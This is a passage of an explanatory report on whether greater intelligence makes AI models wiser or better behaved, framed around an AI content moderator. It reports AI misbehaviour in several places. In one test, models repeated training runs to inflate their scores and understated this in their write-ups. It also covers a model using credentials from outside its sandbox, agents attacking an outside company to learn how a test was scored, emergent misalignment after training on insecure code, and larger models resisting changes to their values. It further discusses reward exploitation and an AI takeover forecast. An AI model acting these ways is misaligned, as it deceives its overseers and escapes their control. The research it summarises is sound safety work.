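| Noticing what matters | Sees that people in a "January" photo are wearing summer clothes | Bury one decisive detail in a long case |
| Weighing values that conflict | Considers both a crime victim's privacy and the public's interest in the crime | Have experienced people assess its reasons |
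| Calibration | Is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure | Compare its confidence with the results over many cases |
| Knowing when to defer | Asks a speaker of the dialect before ruling on a joke | Include cases it cannot settle alone |
| Learning from mistakes | Stops making an error after users win appeals | Give feedback, then try similar cases |

Calibration is different from accuracy. Suppose two AI checkers each label 1,000 posts false, and each is correct on 800 of them. The first reports 80% confidence in every label, and the second reports 99%. If the platform removes posts only when the reported confidence is at least 95%, it will remove none of the posts the first checker labelled and leave all 1,000 for people to review. It will remove all 1,000 posts the second checker labelled, including 200 true ones.

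The best person to defer to isn't always the cleverest. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. An AI moderator might likewise have to defer to a volunteer who knows much less than it does about almost everything but grew up in the town where a rumour started.

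Weighing values is the hardest part to test, because there is often no agreed answer. Assessors can check whether a moderator has overlooked something or contradicted itself. If it has done neither and they still disagree with its decision, they may have different values.

### Clever people and their own side

More intelligent people tend to reason better, but the relationship is loose. *What intelligence tests miss*, published by the British Psychological Society (BPS), reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60% of people in the top half for intelligence are also in the top half for reasoning, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

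Some psychologists doubt that rationality and intelligence are separate. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that tests of rationality usually set people new problems, and that solving new problems is what psychologists mean by fluid intelligence. This is a fair challenge to the general distinction, but one failure of reasoning seems to have very little to do with intelligence, and it is especially important in a moderator.

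Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have studied *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours your own opinions or your own group. In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Of these students, 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it really described, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent half of the students were just as biased as the rest.

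The researchers also looked at 15 beliefs on which people tend to favour their own side. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more intelligent students were no less biased on any of the 15. University students vary less in intelligence than the general public, which could hide a relationship, but several of the correlations in this research were zero, not just small. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports that even a habit of open-minded thinking, which predicts less of most other biases, did not predict less myside bias.

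Intelligence does help when people know that they should set their opinions aside. In some logic puzzles, the instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true, even absurd ones such as "All things that are smoked are good for the health". More intelligent people are better at following this instruction. The questions about cars came with no such instruction. So intelligence seems to help people correct for a bias when they know to look for it, but not to realise on their own that they should look for it.

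This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a developer can put the warning into every request. But the warning will cover only the biases the developer has thought of.

According to a well-known theory, clever people are *more* partisan because they are better at defending their side. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested this in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, using five contentious issues and a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People interpreted a table of data more accurately when the result suited their politics. But those who were good with numbers were more accurate whichever side the result favoured, which contradicts the theory.

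A moderator that improved in this way would make fewer mistakes but would not become fairer. Suppose a weak reasoner gets 60% of cases right when the answer suits its side and 50% when it doesn't, while a strong reasoner gets 80% and 70%. Both sides are better off with the strong reasoner. But the weak reasoner's error rate is 1.25 times as high when the answer doesn't suit its side (50% against 40%), and the strong reasoner's is 1.5 times as high (30% against 20%). The other side would have fewer mistakes to complain about, but stronger evidence that the moderator was biased.

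### Wise reasoning

Other psychologists have tried to measure wisdom directly. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) describes a method in which people think aloud about a problem, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters then score the answers for qualities such as knowledge of life, attention to context and awareness of uncertainty. Other researchers ask people how they dealt with a real conflict, which is easier but relies on people to judge their own wisdom.

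*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) uses a letter to an advice columnist to show how wise reasoning differs from intelligence. A woman complains that her husband keeps showing political news clips to visiting friends. An intelligent but self-centred person in her position might build a case against him by listing every time he has done it. A wise reasoner would consider his motives, whether he will stop after the election, and what the friends think.

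Grossmann and Brienza report only a weak positive relationship between wise reasoning and intelligence. *How to measure wisdom* compared four measures of wisdom with two mental tests. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.22 for inductive reasoning, which is the ability to find a rule behind examples, and from 0.12 to 0.18 for vocabulary. Some of this weakness may come from the measures, since researchers still define wisdom in many different ways. But even a correlation of 0.22 would leave plenty of very intelligent people who are not wise.

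Grossmann and Brienza found that people's wisdom varied at least as much from day to day as it did between people. So a few impressive answers are weak evidence that someone has good judgement in general, and it would be rash to assume that AI models are more consistent without testing them on many cases.

People also tend to reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own. Huynh and his co-authors call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave others better advice than he followed. The paradox may be an argument for AI moderators, which would mostly rule on other people's quarrels. The exceptions would be posts about the company that built the moderator and appeals against the moderator's own decisions.

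### Are brighter minds kinder?

This section has assumed that the moderator has good aims, but some people think intelligence would also give it good aims. Alan Thompson, an AI consultant who used to chair the international committee for gifted families at Mensa, the high-IQ society, argues that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". In *Solace*, Thompson (2025) relies mainly on studies of gifted children. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman found that gifted nine-year-olds scored as well on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability as typical 14-year-olds. Later researchers described very gifted children who defended classmates from teasing and rescued injured animals.

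Terman's result may show only that clever children grow up faster. A nine-year-old who is as trustworthy as a typical 14-year-old need not become an unusually trustworthy adult. Thompson says that Terman's children went on to have low crime rates. But Terman found many of them by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils, and teachers may have been less likely to name clever children who stole.

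Thompson treats Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose IQ was 167, as a rare exception and blames a traumatic hospital stay when he was a baby. This may be right about Kaczynski, but if we explain away every cruel genius as damaged, we could never find evidence against the claim that intelligence brings benevolence.

Research on ordinary adults gives little support to the claim that intelligence brings kindness. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 162,636 people. Of the five broad personality traits, intelligence correlated most strongly with openness (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09). Its correlation with agreeableness, the trait that includes compassion, was weaker than either. Even a correlation of 0.09 would put only about 53% of the more intelligent half of people in the more agreeable half. The personality data are mostly people's descriptions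 of themselves, so they don't settle how people behave, but if intelligence brought kindness, we would expect a much larger correlation.

Wisdom is more plausibly linked with kindness than intelligence is. *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* cites several studies that connect features of wise reasoning, such as intellectual humility, with helpful attitudes and behaviour, though either could cause the other. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* proposes a model in which concern for others helps determine whether people use their knowledge wisely at all. This is close to Aristotle's view, and it would mean that an AI system has to care about people before it can be wise.

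### What AI systems know about their own limits

Johnson and colleagues think AI has become smart without becoming wise, and that it mainly lacks *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. In their account, a wise person has many rules of thumb, such as "trust your own judgement" and "trust the experts", and uses metacognition to check whether they have the information a rule needs, choose between conflicting rules, and reject results that make no sense. They argue that language models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

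They blame this partly on training, which usually rewards a model for its answers rather than for how it reached them. A moderator that removes a fake quotation because it is biased against the politician quoted will get the same reward from a human judge as one that looked for the source.

Johnson and colleagues' evidence comes from models available by early 2025, and newer ones may well be better. Good metacognition also wouldn't guarantee good aims, because it is useful for almost any goal. A swindler who knows which lies he can't tell convincingly will deceive people more successfully. The researchers hope that wise machines would be more cooperative, as people with good metacognition tend to be, but they list the misuse of wise AI as an open question.

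A more recent experiment suggests that a model can know the limits of its work and still fail to report them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train AI models. Epoch AI compared their results with a human method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

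Both models reported better results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If such a method has a 10% chance of looking like an improvement in any one run, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). In its working, Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own extra runs. Both models also made their methods seem more original than they were.

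Owen and Bye say that the models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, so poor metacognition can't be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating or were confused about what the task allowed. Aristotle remarked that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who can't help it, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom. If an AI moderator audited itself until it got a flattering error rate, that would be worse if it knew exactly what was wrong with the figure.

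AI's overconfidence does much less damage in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it had passed several independent checks by the next day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many evaluations have found AI agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that research can involve much more than this. Ordinary work can too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

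There is also evidence of good judgement in AI, some of it from older models. Thompson cites Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who has won eight cases at the US Supreme Court. In 2024 Unikowsky tried Claude 3 on the Court's cases and often found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's own. These cases involve many conflicting values, and no computer can check the answers.

Thompson also reports that Microsoft researchers gave AI models the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to rank the considerations in a moral dilemma. It measures how much weight they give to general principles, compared with self-interest or convention. GPT-3 scored 29.84, about the same as an average high-school student, and GPT-4 scored 55.68, well above the university average of 44.1. The researchers added dilemmas of their own that the models could not have seen in training. In one, a teacher in India has to hide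 that he eats meat to be accepted by a vegetarian community.

These results make it hard to argue that AI can't weigh values sensibly. But in both cases, people had already identified much of what mattered. By the time a case reaches the Supreme Court, lawyers have spent years picking out the relevant facts and arguments, and the Defining Issues Test lists the considerations for people to rank. A moderator has to identify what matters in a post without that help. A model may also rank moral considerations well but fail to act on them, like the professor of ethics in the last section.

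### A post that quotes a slur

Suppose a mother writes on a social network that a man on the bus called her son a racial slur, and that none of the other passengers said anything. She spells out the word. The network's rules ban racial slurs. What should an AI moderator do?

A simple banned-word filter would delete the post. A moderator with any judgement will see that she is quoting the word to condemn it, and that the rule was meant for people like the man on the bus. This is an easy example of good judgement, which Aristotle described as the ability to see what is fair in the particular case.

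The case becomes harder if the author might be lying. Racists could invent such stories to get the word past the moderators. Let $p$ be the probability that the post is really an attack, $A$ the harm of leaving an attack up, and $C$ the harm of removing an honest complaint. Removing the post does less harm on average if $pA > (1-p)C$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{A + C}$$

If silencing an honest mother is four times as bad as leaving an attack up, the moderator should remove the post only if $p$ is above 0.8. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. So if $p$ is 0.7, two well-calibrated moderators could agree on all the facts and still make opposite decisions.

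More knowledge can settle that disagreement. The author's earlier posts, the replies from her friends or a local news report about the incident might bring $p$ close to 0 or 1, and then both moderators would do the same thing. The word may also be an insult in one city and a friendly greeting in another, and people who live there could explain what it means. Intelligence is very useful for all of this, and an AI that could read the whole thread in a second would have an advantage over a tired human reviewer.

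Suppose the moderator is certain that the mother is telling the truth. Everyone who scrolls past will still see the word, including people who have had it shouted at them. Some of them would rather not see it. Others want it spelled out, because "a racial slur" sounds milder than what the boy heard. The mother may feel that it is her story and that she should choose the words.

A clever moderator might find a compromise, such as blurring the word until a reader taps on it. That would spare some people without silencing her, but fewer readers would see what happened, and she might feel that the network was treating her as the offender. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an AI could lean towards inaction when an action might be harmful by somebody's standards. Here that would mean leaving the post as it is, and the readers who don't want to see the word object to that.

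Research could show how many readers the word would upset, how badly, and how many more would take the story seriously if they saw the word. Even with those findings, someone would still have to choose how much one reader's distress should count against another's understanding, and whether the mother's wishes should outweigh both, just as someone had to choose how many minutes of reading would make up for angering one reader.

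## Whether more capable AI models behave better

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, but a social network that wants an AI moderator has to choose from the models that companies sell. If the most capable of these also behave best, the network could buy the most capable one and worry less about its aims. Many people seem to expect this to work.

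### What people expect of a smarter machine

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this expectation in nine studies with 3,895 people, most of them British. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. In four pilot studies, participants read about AI in general or a particular system, and those who read that it was more intelligent expected it to be more moral. One pilot described an AI that had made a breakthrough in vaccine research. That could make any system look kind, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

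In the five main studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In the first, 695 people read that experts had rated OmegaAI or Tom as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected the intelligent agents to be more moral than the unintelligent ones. The agent's described intelligence explained about 11% of the variation in their morality ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the design. Participants also expected the moral agents to be more intelligent, and thought an immoral Tom especially stupid.

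In the second study, 739 people were given a story in which either Tom or OmegaAI suddenly went from very low to superhuman intelligence, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Tom's morality about 0.2 points higher after the change and OmegaAI's about 1.1 points higher, though the story mentioned no change in how much either cared about anyone.

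These participants may have meant only that a cleverer agent would know more about right and wrong, so Myers and Everett split morality into two parts. *Moral competence* covers understanding moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out well or badly, and explaining why actions are right or wrong. *Moral motivation* covers wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers also told participants that "intelligence" meant only an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they were, which is close to the narrow sense used in this report.

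Participants still expected intelligence to bring both parts of morality. When 353 people read about an agent with high or low intelligence, the difference explained 50% of the variation in their ratings of moral competence and 16% for moral motivation, again after allowing for the other factors. Another 362 people rated an agent before and after a jump in its intelligence. Their average ratings changed as follows, in points on the same 7-point scale:

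| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (could be chance) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The second row matters most. It is reasonable to expect competence to rise, because understanding moral norms takes some intelligence. But participants also expected a machine that had become better at reaching any goal to care more about people, and they expected this more of the machine than of the man. We might have predicted the opposite, since humans depend on each other's cooperation, which gives a clever human reasons to be decent that a machine may lack.

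In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how much the jump in intelligence would change each trait. Participants expected moral motivation to rise by about 0.9 standard deviations for both Tom and OmegaAI, so the earlier gap between human and AI disappeared. They expected trustworthiness to rise by 0.78 standard deviations for the AI and 0.22 for Tom. People who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. After controlling for motivation, Myers and Everett found that expecting a larger rise in competence went with slightly less trust. That makes sense, because someone who understands morality perfectly but doesn't care about it would be good at deceiving people.

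The results on danger were less consistent. Participants in the last study expected the smarter AI to be more dangerous, those in the table thought it would be slightly less dangerous, and in two other main studies intelligence made no clear difference to how dangerous the AI seemed. Myers and Everett suggest that people think a more capable machine can do more harm but will want to do less.

The main finding has other possible explanations. Participants knew little about OmegaAI beyond its intelligence, so they may have relied on that. A halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect spreads to others, may also have contributed. Myers and Everett doubt that this fully explains the finding, because intelligence raised perceived competence more than motivation and affected Tom and OmegaAI differently. Participants may instead have assumed that whoever built a brilliant AI would also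 have made it ethical, though this wouldn't explain why they expected the same of Tom. The agents were also imaginary, and participants might think differently after a real AI had deleted their posts.

### Advice that people like

People also rate real AI advice highly. Danica Dillion and her colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes a New York Times column called The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas without being told that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a companion study, 501 Americans rated moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5 slightly above those of other participants.

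The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the method in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He said that someone reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time, and that the average of many quick opinions need not be more reliable than Appiah's judgement. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises the same concern about style in reply to an earlier study, in which people had rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of university students.

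In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out another problem, that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of Appiah's answers. They used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release and gave the model one example of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. Participants chose the AI's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, which is too close to an even split to show a preference.

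People like this advice more once they have read it. In a second experiment with 642 people, participants said in advance that they would rather hear from an AI than from a human expert in only 27.4% of cases. Participants who saw both answers found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases when the answers were labelled and 53.7% when they were not. The first two figures come from slightly different questions, so the wording may explain some of the rise. Even so, the results fit with Myers and Everett's, since people can expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral and still prefer to take their dilemmas to a human.

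Like the professor of ethics, a model could give good advice without being motivated to follow it. The popularity of its advice doesn't prove moral competence either, because advice can be persuasive without being sound. In the PsyPost article *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier, who studied such advice, said that it contains several biases and inconsistencies despite its high ratings.

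### Bigger models and public opinion

Some evidence suggests that more capable models make moral choices more like people's. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 models and model settings thousands of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about a self-driving car that can't avoid a fatal accident. For example, the car might have to kill either two elderly pedestrians or one young passenger. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

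For each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people at risk, Takemoto measured how much it changed a model's choices. If a model spares the young side in 75% of cases and the old side in 25%, the effect of age is 0.5, which is roughly the human figure. He then calculated the distance between the model's nine effects $m_k$ and the human ones $h_k$:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k - h_k)^2}$$

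A model that weighed everything exactly as the average participant did would have a distance $D$ of 0. Larger models came closer to this, with $D \propto S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the distance by about 21%, since $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$, and halving the distance would require a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before they answer also had smaller distances, especially among the small models.

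*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance among the models whose size was public. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with 1 to 3 billion.

But a model that is closer to public opinion isn't necessarily better. Moral Machine participants preferred to save people of high status (an effect of 0.3) and people who were physically fit (0.2). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus leaned the other way on both, which contributed to its large distance of 1.2 from the public's preferences. A model that agreed with the public about everything else but gave no weight to status or fitness would have a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.36$, so it would count as worse than a model that also shared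 those two preferences. Yet it would come closer to following Germany's ethics code for automated driving, under which people should be treated equally regardless of such traits.

Newer models were not reliably closer to public opinion either. Ahmad and Takemoto found that the Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a distance from human opinion of 0.8 in version 3 and 1.6 in version 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-4 had distances of 0.6 to 0.8, but most of the newer GPT-4o models had distances of 0.9 to 1.0. The two Llama models were the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. The most likely explanation is a change in training.

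A model's moral outlook can also change in ways that people disagree about. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A utilitarian might say that the smarter version had got closer to the truth. The paper suggests less flattering possible explanations, such as that the developers' own ethics influenced the model, or that adding up lives is easier for a machine than respecting rights.

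A simpler explanation for Takemoto's result is that larger models are better at predicting what people think. This ability is useful in a moderator, but a model can predict people's moral opinions without sharing them, as noted earlier. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, a 2026 report from Ohio State University, shows that the ability also had limits in older models. Their moral ratings of 60 situations rose and fell with those of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60.

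### Safety training as the explanation

Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to agree better with people's moral intuitions, but they attribute this to the developers' safety work. Developers tune models on people's ratings, train them on written principles, and pay testers to provoke bad behaviour, which the developers then try to correct. The companies with the most capable models can also afford the most safety work.

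Differences in safety training could produce a correlation between ability and good behaviour even if ability had no effect. Suppose that models with thorough safety training misbehave in 2% of tests and models with light training in 10%, regardless of ability. If nine in ten strong models get thorough training but only one in ten weak models does, strong models will misbehave in 2.8% of tests on average and weak ones in 9.2%. A buyer who saw only these averages might conclude that intelligence makes models better behaved, and would then expect a new strong model to misbehave in 2.8% of tests even if it had received light training and would misbehave in 10%.

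Takemoto's data can't separate the two explanations. He controlled for model family and release date, but he mostly chose models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or to chat, because models without this training often gave unusable answers. He found no effect of release date, but this is weak evidence against an effect of improved training, because 95% of his models came from 2024 and 2025.

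If Myers and Everett's explanation is right, voters and politicians who believe that smarter AI is automatically safer may see less need to demand the safety work that makes it safe. Their belief could be roughly true today and later become false, partly because it reduced the pressure for that work.

To find out what training does, researchers need to change the training and keep the model the same.

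### How a narrow lesson spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, did this by accident. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time.

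The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never gave a harmful answer, but the retrained model did 20% of the time. It recommended that AI enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and gave dangerous advice to people with innocent questions. Betley and his colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

They ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code also had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the examples, which is malicious when an assistant secretly plants security holes in a customer's program but not when it writes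 them for a teacher.

Training a model on numbers can also make it give harmful answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, which often included 666 and 911. GPT-4o then gave some harmful answers, mostly when the questions had a similar format to the training examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that training on numbers from a misaligned model could make another model misaligned even after researchers removed the numbers with obvious bad associations.

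The effect was larger in more capable models, which is the finding that counts most against the hope that intelligence protects against bad aims. It was almost absent in the weaker models, but occurred in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. Other researchers found that it also grew with size in two of the three model families they tested. More capable models seem to generalize more broadly from the same bad examples. Intelligence did not help these models recognize that what they had learned was bad and reject it.

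Other teams have produced the effect with bad medical advice and extreme sports tips. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that the model's internal activity before the extra training can help predict which questions it will later answer badly.

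These experiments have limits. Betley and colleagues used eight main questions they had selected, and another AI model graded the answers. They say their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the training data came from other AI models rather than from people. In most of the harmful answers, the model only said something harmful, such as that AI should enslave humans, and did not try to do it.

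Even if the experiments don't predict real harm, they show at least one case in which training changed a model's behaviour while its ability stayed roughly the same. GPT-4o's behaviour changed dramatically after training on a few thousand coding examples, which can't plausibly have made it much more or less intelligent.

Good behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples noticeably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples all came from a single unrelated subject. One explanation is that a model represents something like a character, which OpenAI researchers have called a "toxic persona" in the bad cases, and that training in one area can switch it on or off everywhere. If so, generally good behaviour may be easier to train into a model than it sounds, and also easier to remove by accident.

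### Values that become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether AI models have values. They had 23 models choose which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options so that a tendency to pick "option A" would not be mistaken for a value.

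If a model answered at random, its preferences would often go in circles. It might prefer a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. Circles became rarer as models became more capable, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of the cases sampled. A single ranking of outcomes also predicted the more capable models' choices more accurately. By this measure, more intelligent models have more consistent values, but whether they have better values depends on which values we look at.

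More capable models tended to choose more strongly against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is welcome, although a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models also chose more strongly against having their own values changed. That would be good if their values were good, but it would make mistakes harder to correct, and the researchers found some values that look like mistakes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

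It is worth seeing where a figure like "ten lives for one" comes from, because nobody asked GPT-4o that question directly. The researchers fitted a curve to the value of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Here $b$ is the value of saving one life and $a$ is how much the value rises with the number of lives. To match one Japanese life, the number of American lives has to be

$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a_{\text{US}}}$$

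Suppose the gap between the two values of $b$ is 0.5. The exchange rate is then about 1.6 American lives per Japanese life if $a_{\text{US}}$ is 1, and about 12 if $a_{\text{US}}$ is 0.2. So a model with only a mild preference for Japan could produce a shocking exchange rate if its choices depended little on the number of lives. That would still be a fault, but a different one from placing almost no value on American lives.

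More capable models also had more similar values to each other. Mazeika and his colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. A moral realist might hope that they were all discovering the same moral truth, but the models valued human lives unequally, which makes that seem unlikely. Training could also change these values. In one experiment, the researchers retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including on new questions.

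A more serious doubt is whether the answers predict what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that the preferences implied by a model's decisions describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which models' apparent consistency depended heavily on how researchers asked the questions.

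The link between ability and consistency seems to hold despite this criticism. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found it again using models' choices between real tasks instead of their opinions about states of the world. The evidence for the striking exchange rates is weaker, because they come from opinions. A platform that wants to know whether a moderator treats Americans and Japanese people equally would learn more by giving it matching posts from both groups than by asking which lives it prefers.

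### Strong models with very different records

Recent tests give leading models work to finish and an opportunity to break the rules. In one such test, reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing software. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, in 3.3%.

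Mythos 5.2 is both more capable and better behaved than Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was itself one of the most capable models in the world when it came out in June 2026, and it still broke out in more than a third of the scenarios. Its ability alone would have been a poor reason to choose it as a moderator. The rate fell to less than a tenth within five months. The published figures don't show why, but changes in training seem a likelier cause than a small increase in intelligence. The low figure may also make Mythos 5.2 look better behaved than it is, because it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

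Very capable models from other companies have misbehaved too. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company during a security test. In most cases, the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test was scored.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, worries about a similar motive. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’: the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. He fears that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

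An AI moderator could have this problem if its developer rewards it for having few of its decisions overturned on appeal. It can earn the reward by making good decisions, or by writing explanations so confident or confusing that people don't appeal. A stronger model is more likely than a weak one to find the second method, and will use it whenever it earns more reward. Greater intelligence would then make the moderator's behaviour worse, even though the developer's figures would show an improvement.

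Betley and colleagues describe research in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks became misaligned more broadly, as the models trained on insecure code had. A developer who rewards an AI moderator for cheating on its appeal figures might therefore get one that behaves badly in other ways too.

Christiano's forecast is much more alarming than these experiments alone could support, and other researchers may reasonably put the risk lower. His point about scores doesn't depend on the forecast. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and a more capable model will be better at finding where the measurement differs from the real aim. Developers can improve the measurement, and a capable AI may help them, but the outcome then depends on whether their checks improve as fast as the models do.

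### What a buyer can infer

Ability does seem to help with moral competence. Larger models predict people's moral choices better, and people find AI advice useful.

The case for a link between capability and good aims is much weaker. GPT-4o went from giving no harmful answers to giving them 20% of the time after it was trained on bad code, and Anthropic's strongest models differed more than tenfold in how often they broke out of a sandbox. Behaviour depends on training as well as ability, and developers usually change both at once. So even if today's most capable models are also the best behaved, this doesn't show that their intelligence is the reason, or that next year's models will behave better.

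A better experiment would train models of several sizes with the same safety methods, and models of one size with different methods, and then compare their behaviour. Until someone runs it at the scale of the leading models, a social network would do better to test the particular moderator it plans to use, and to test it again after any extra training. A network might reasonably train a model on past moderation decisions to teach it the network's rules. If those decisions had quietly favoured the owner's friends, the model could learn something broader than the rules.

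## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

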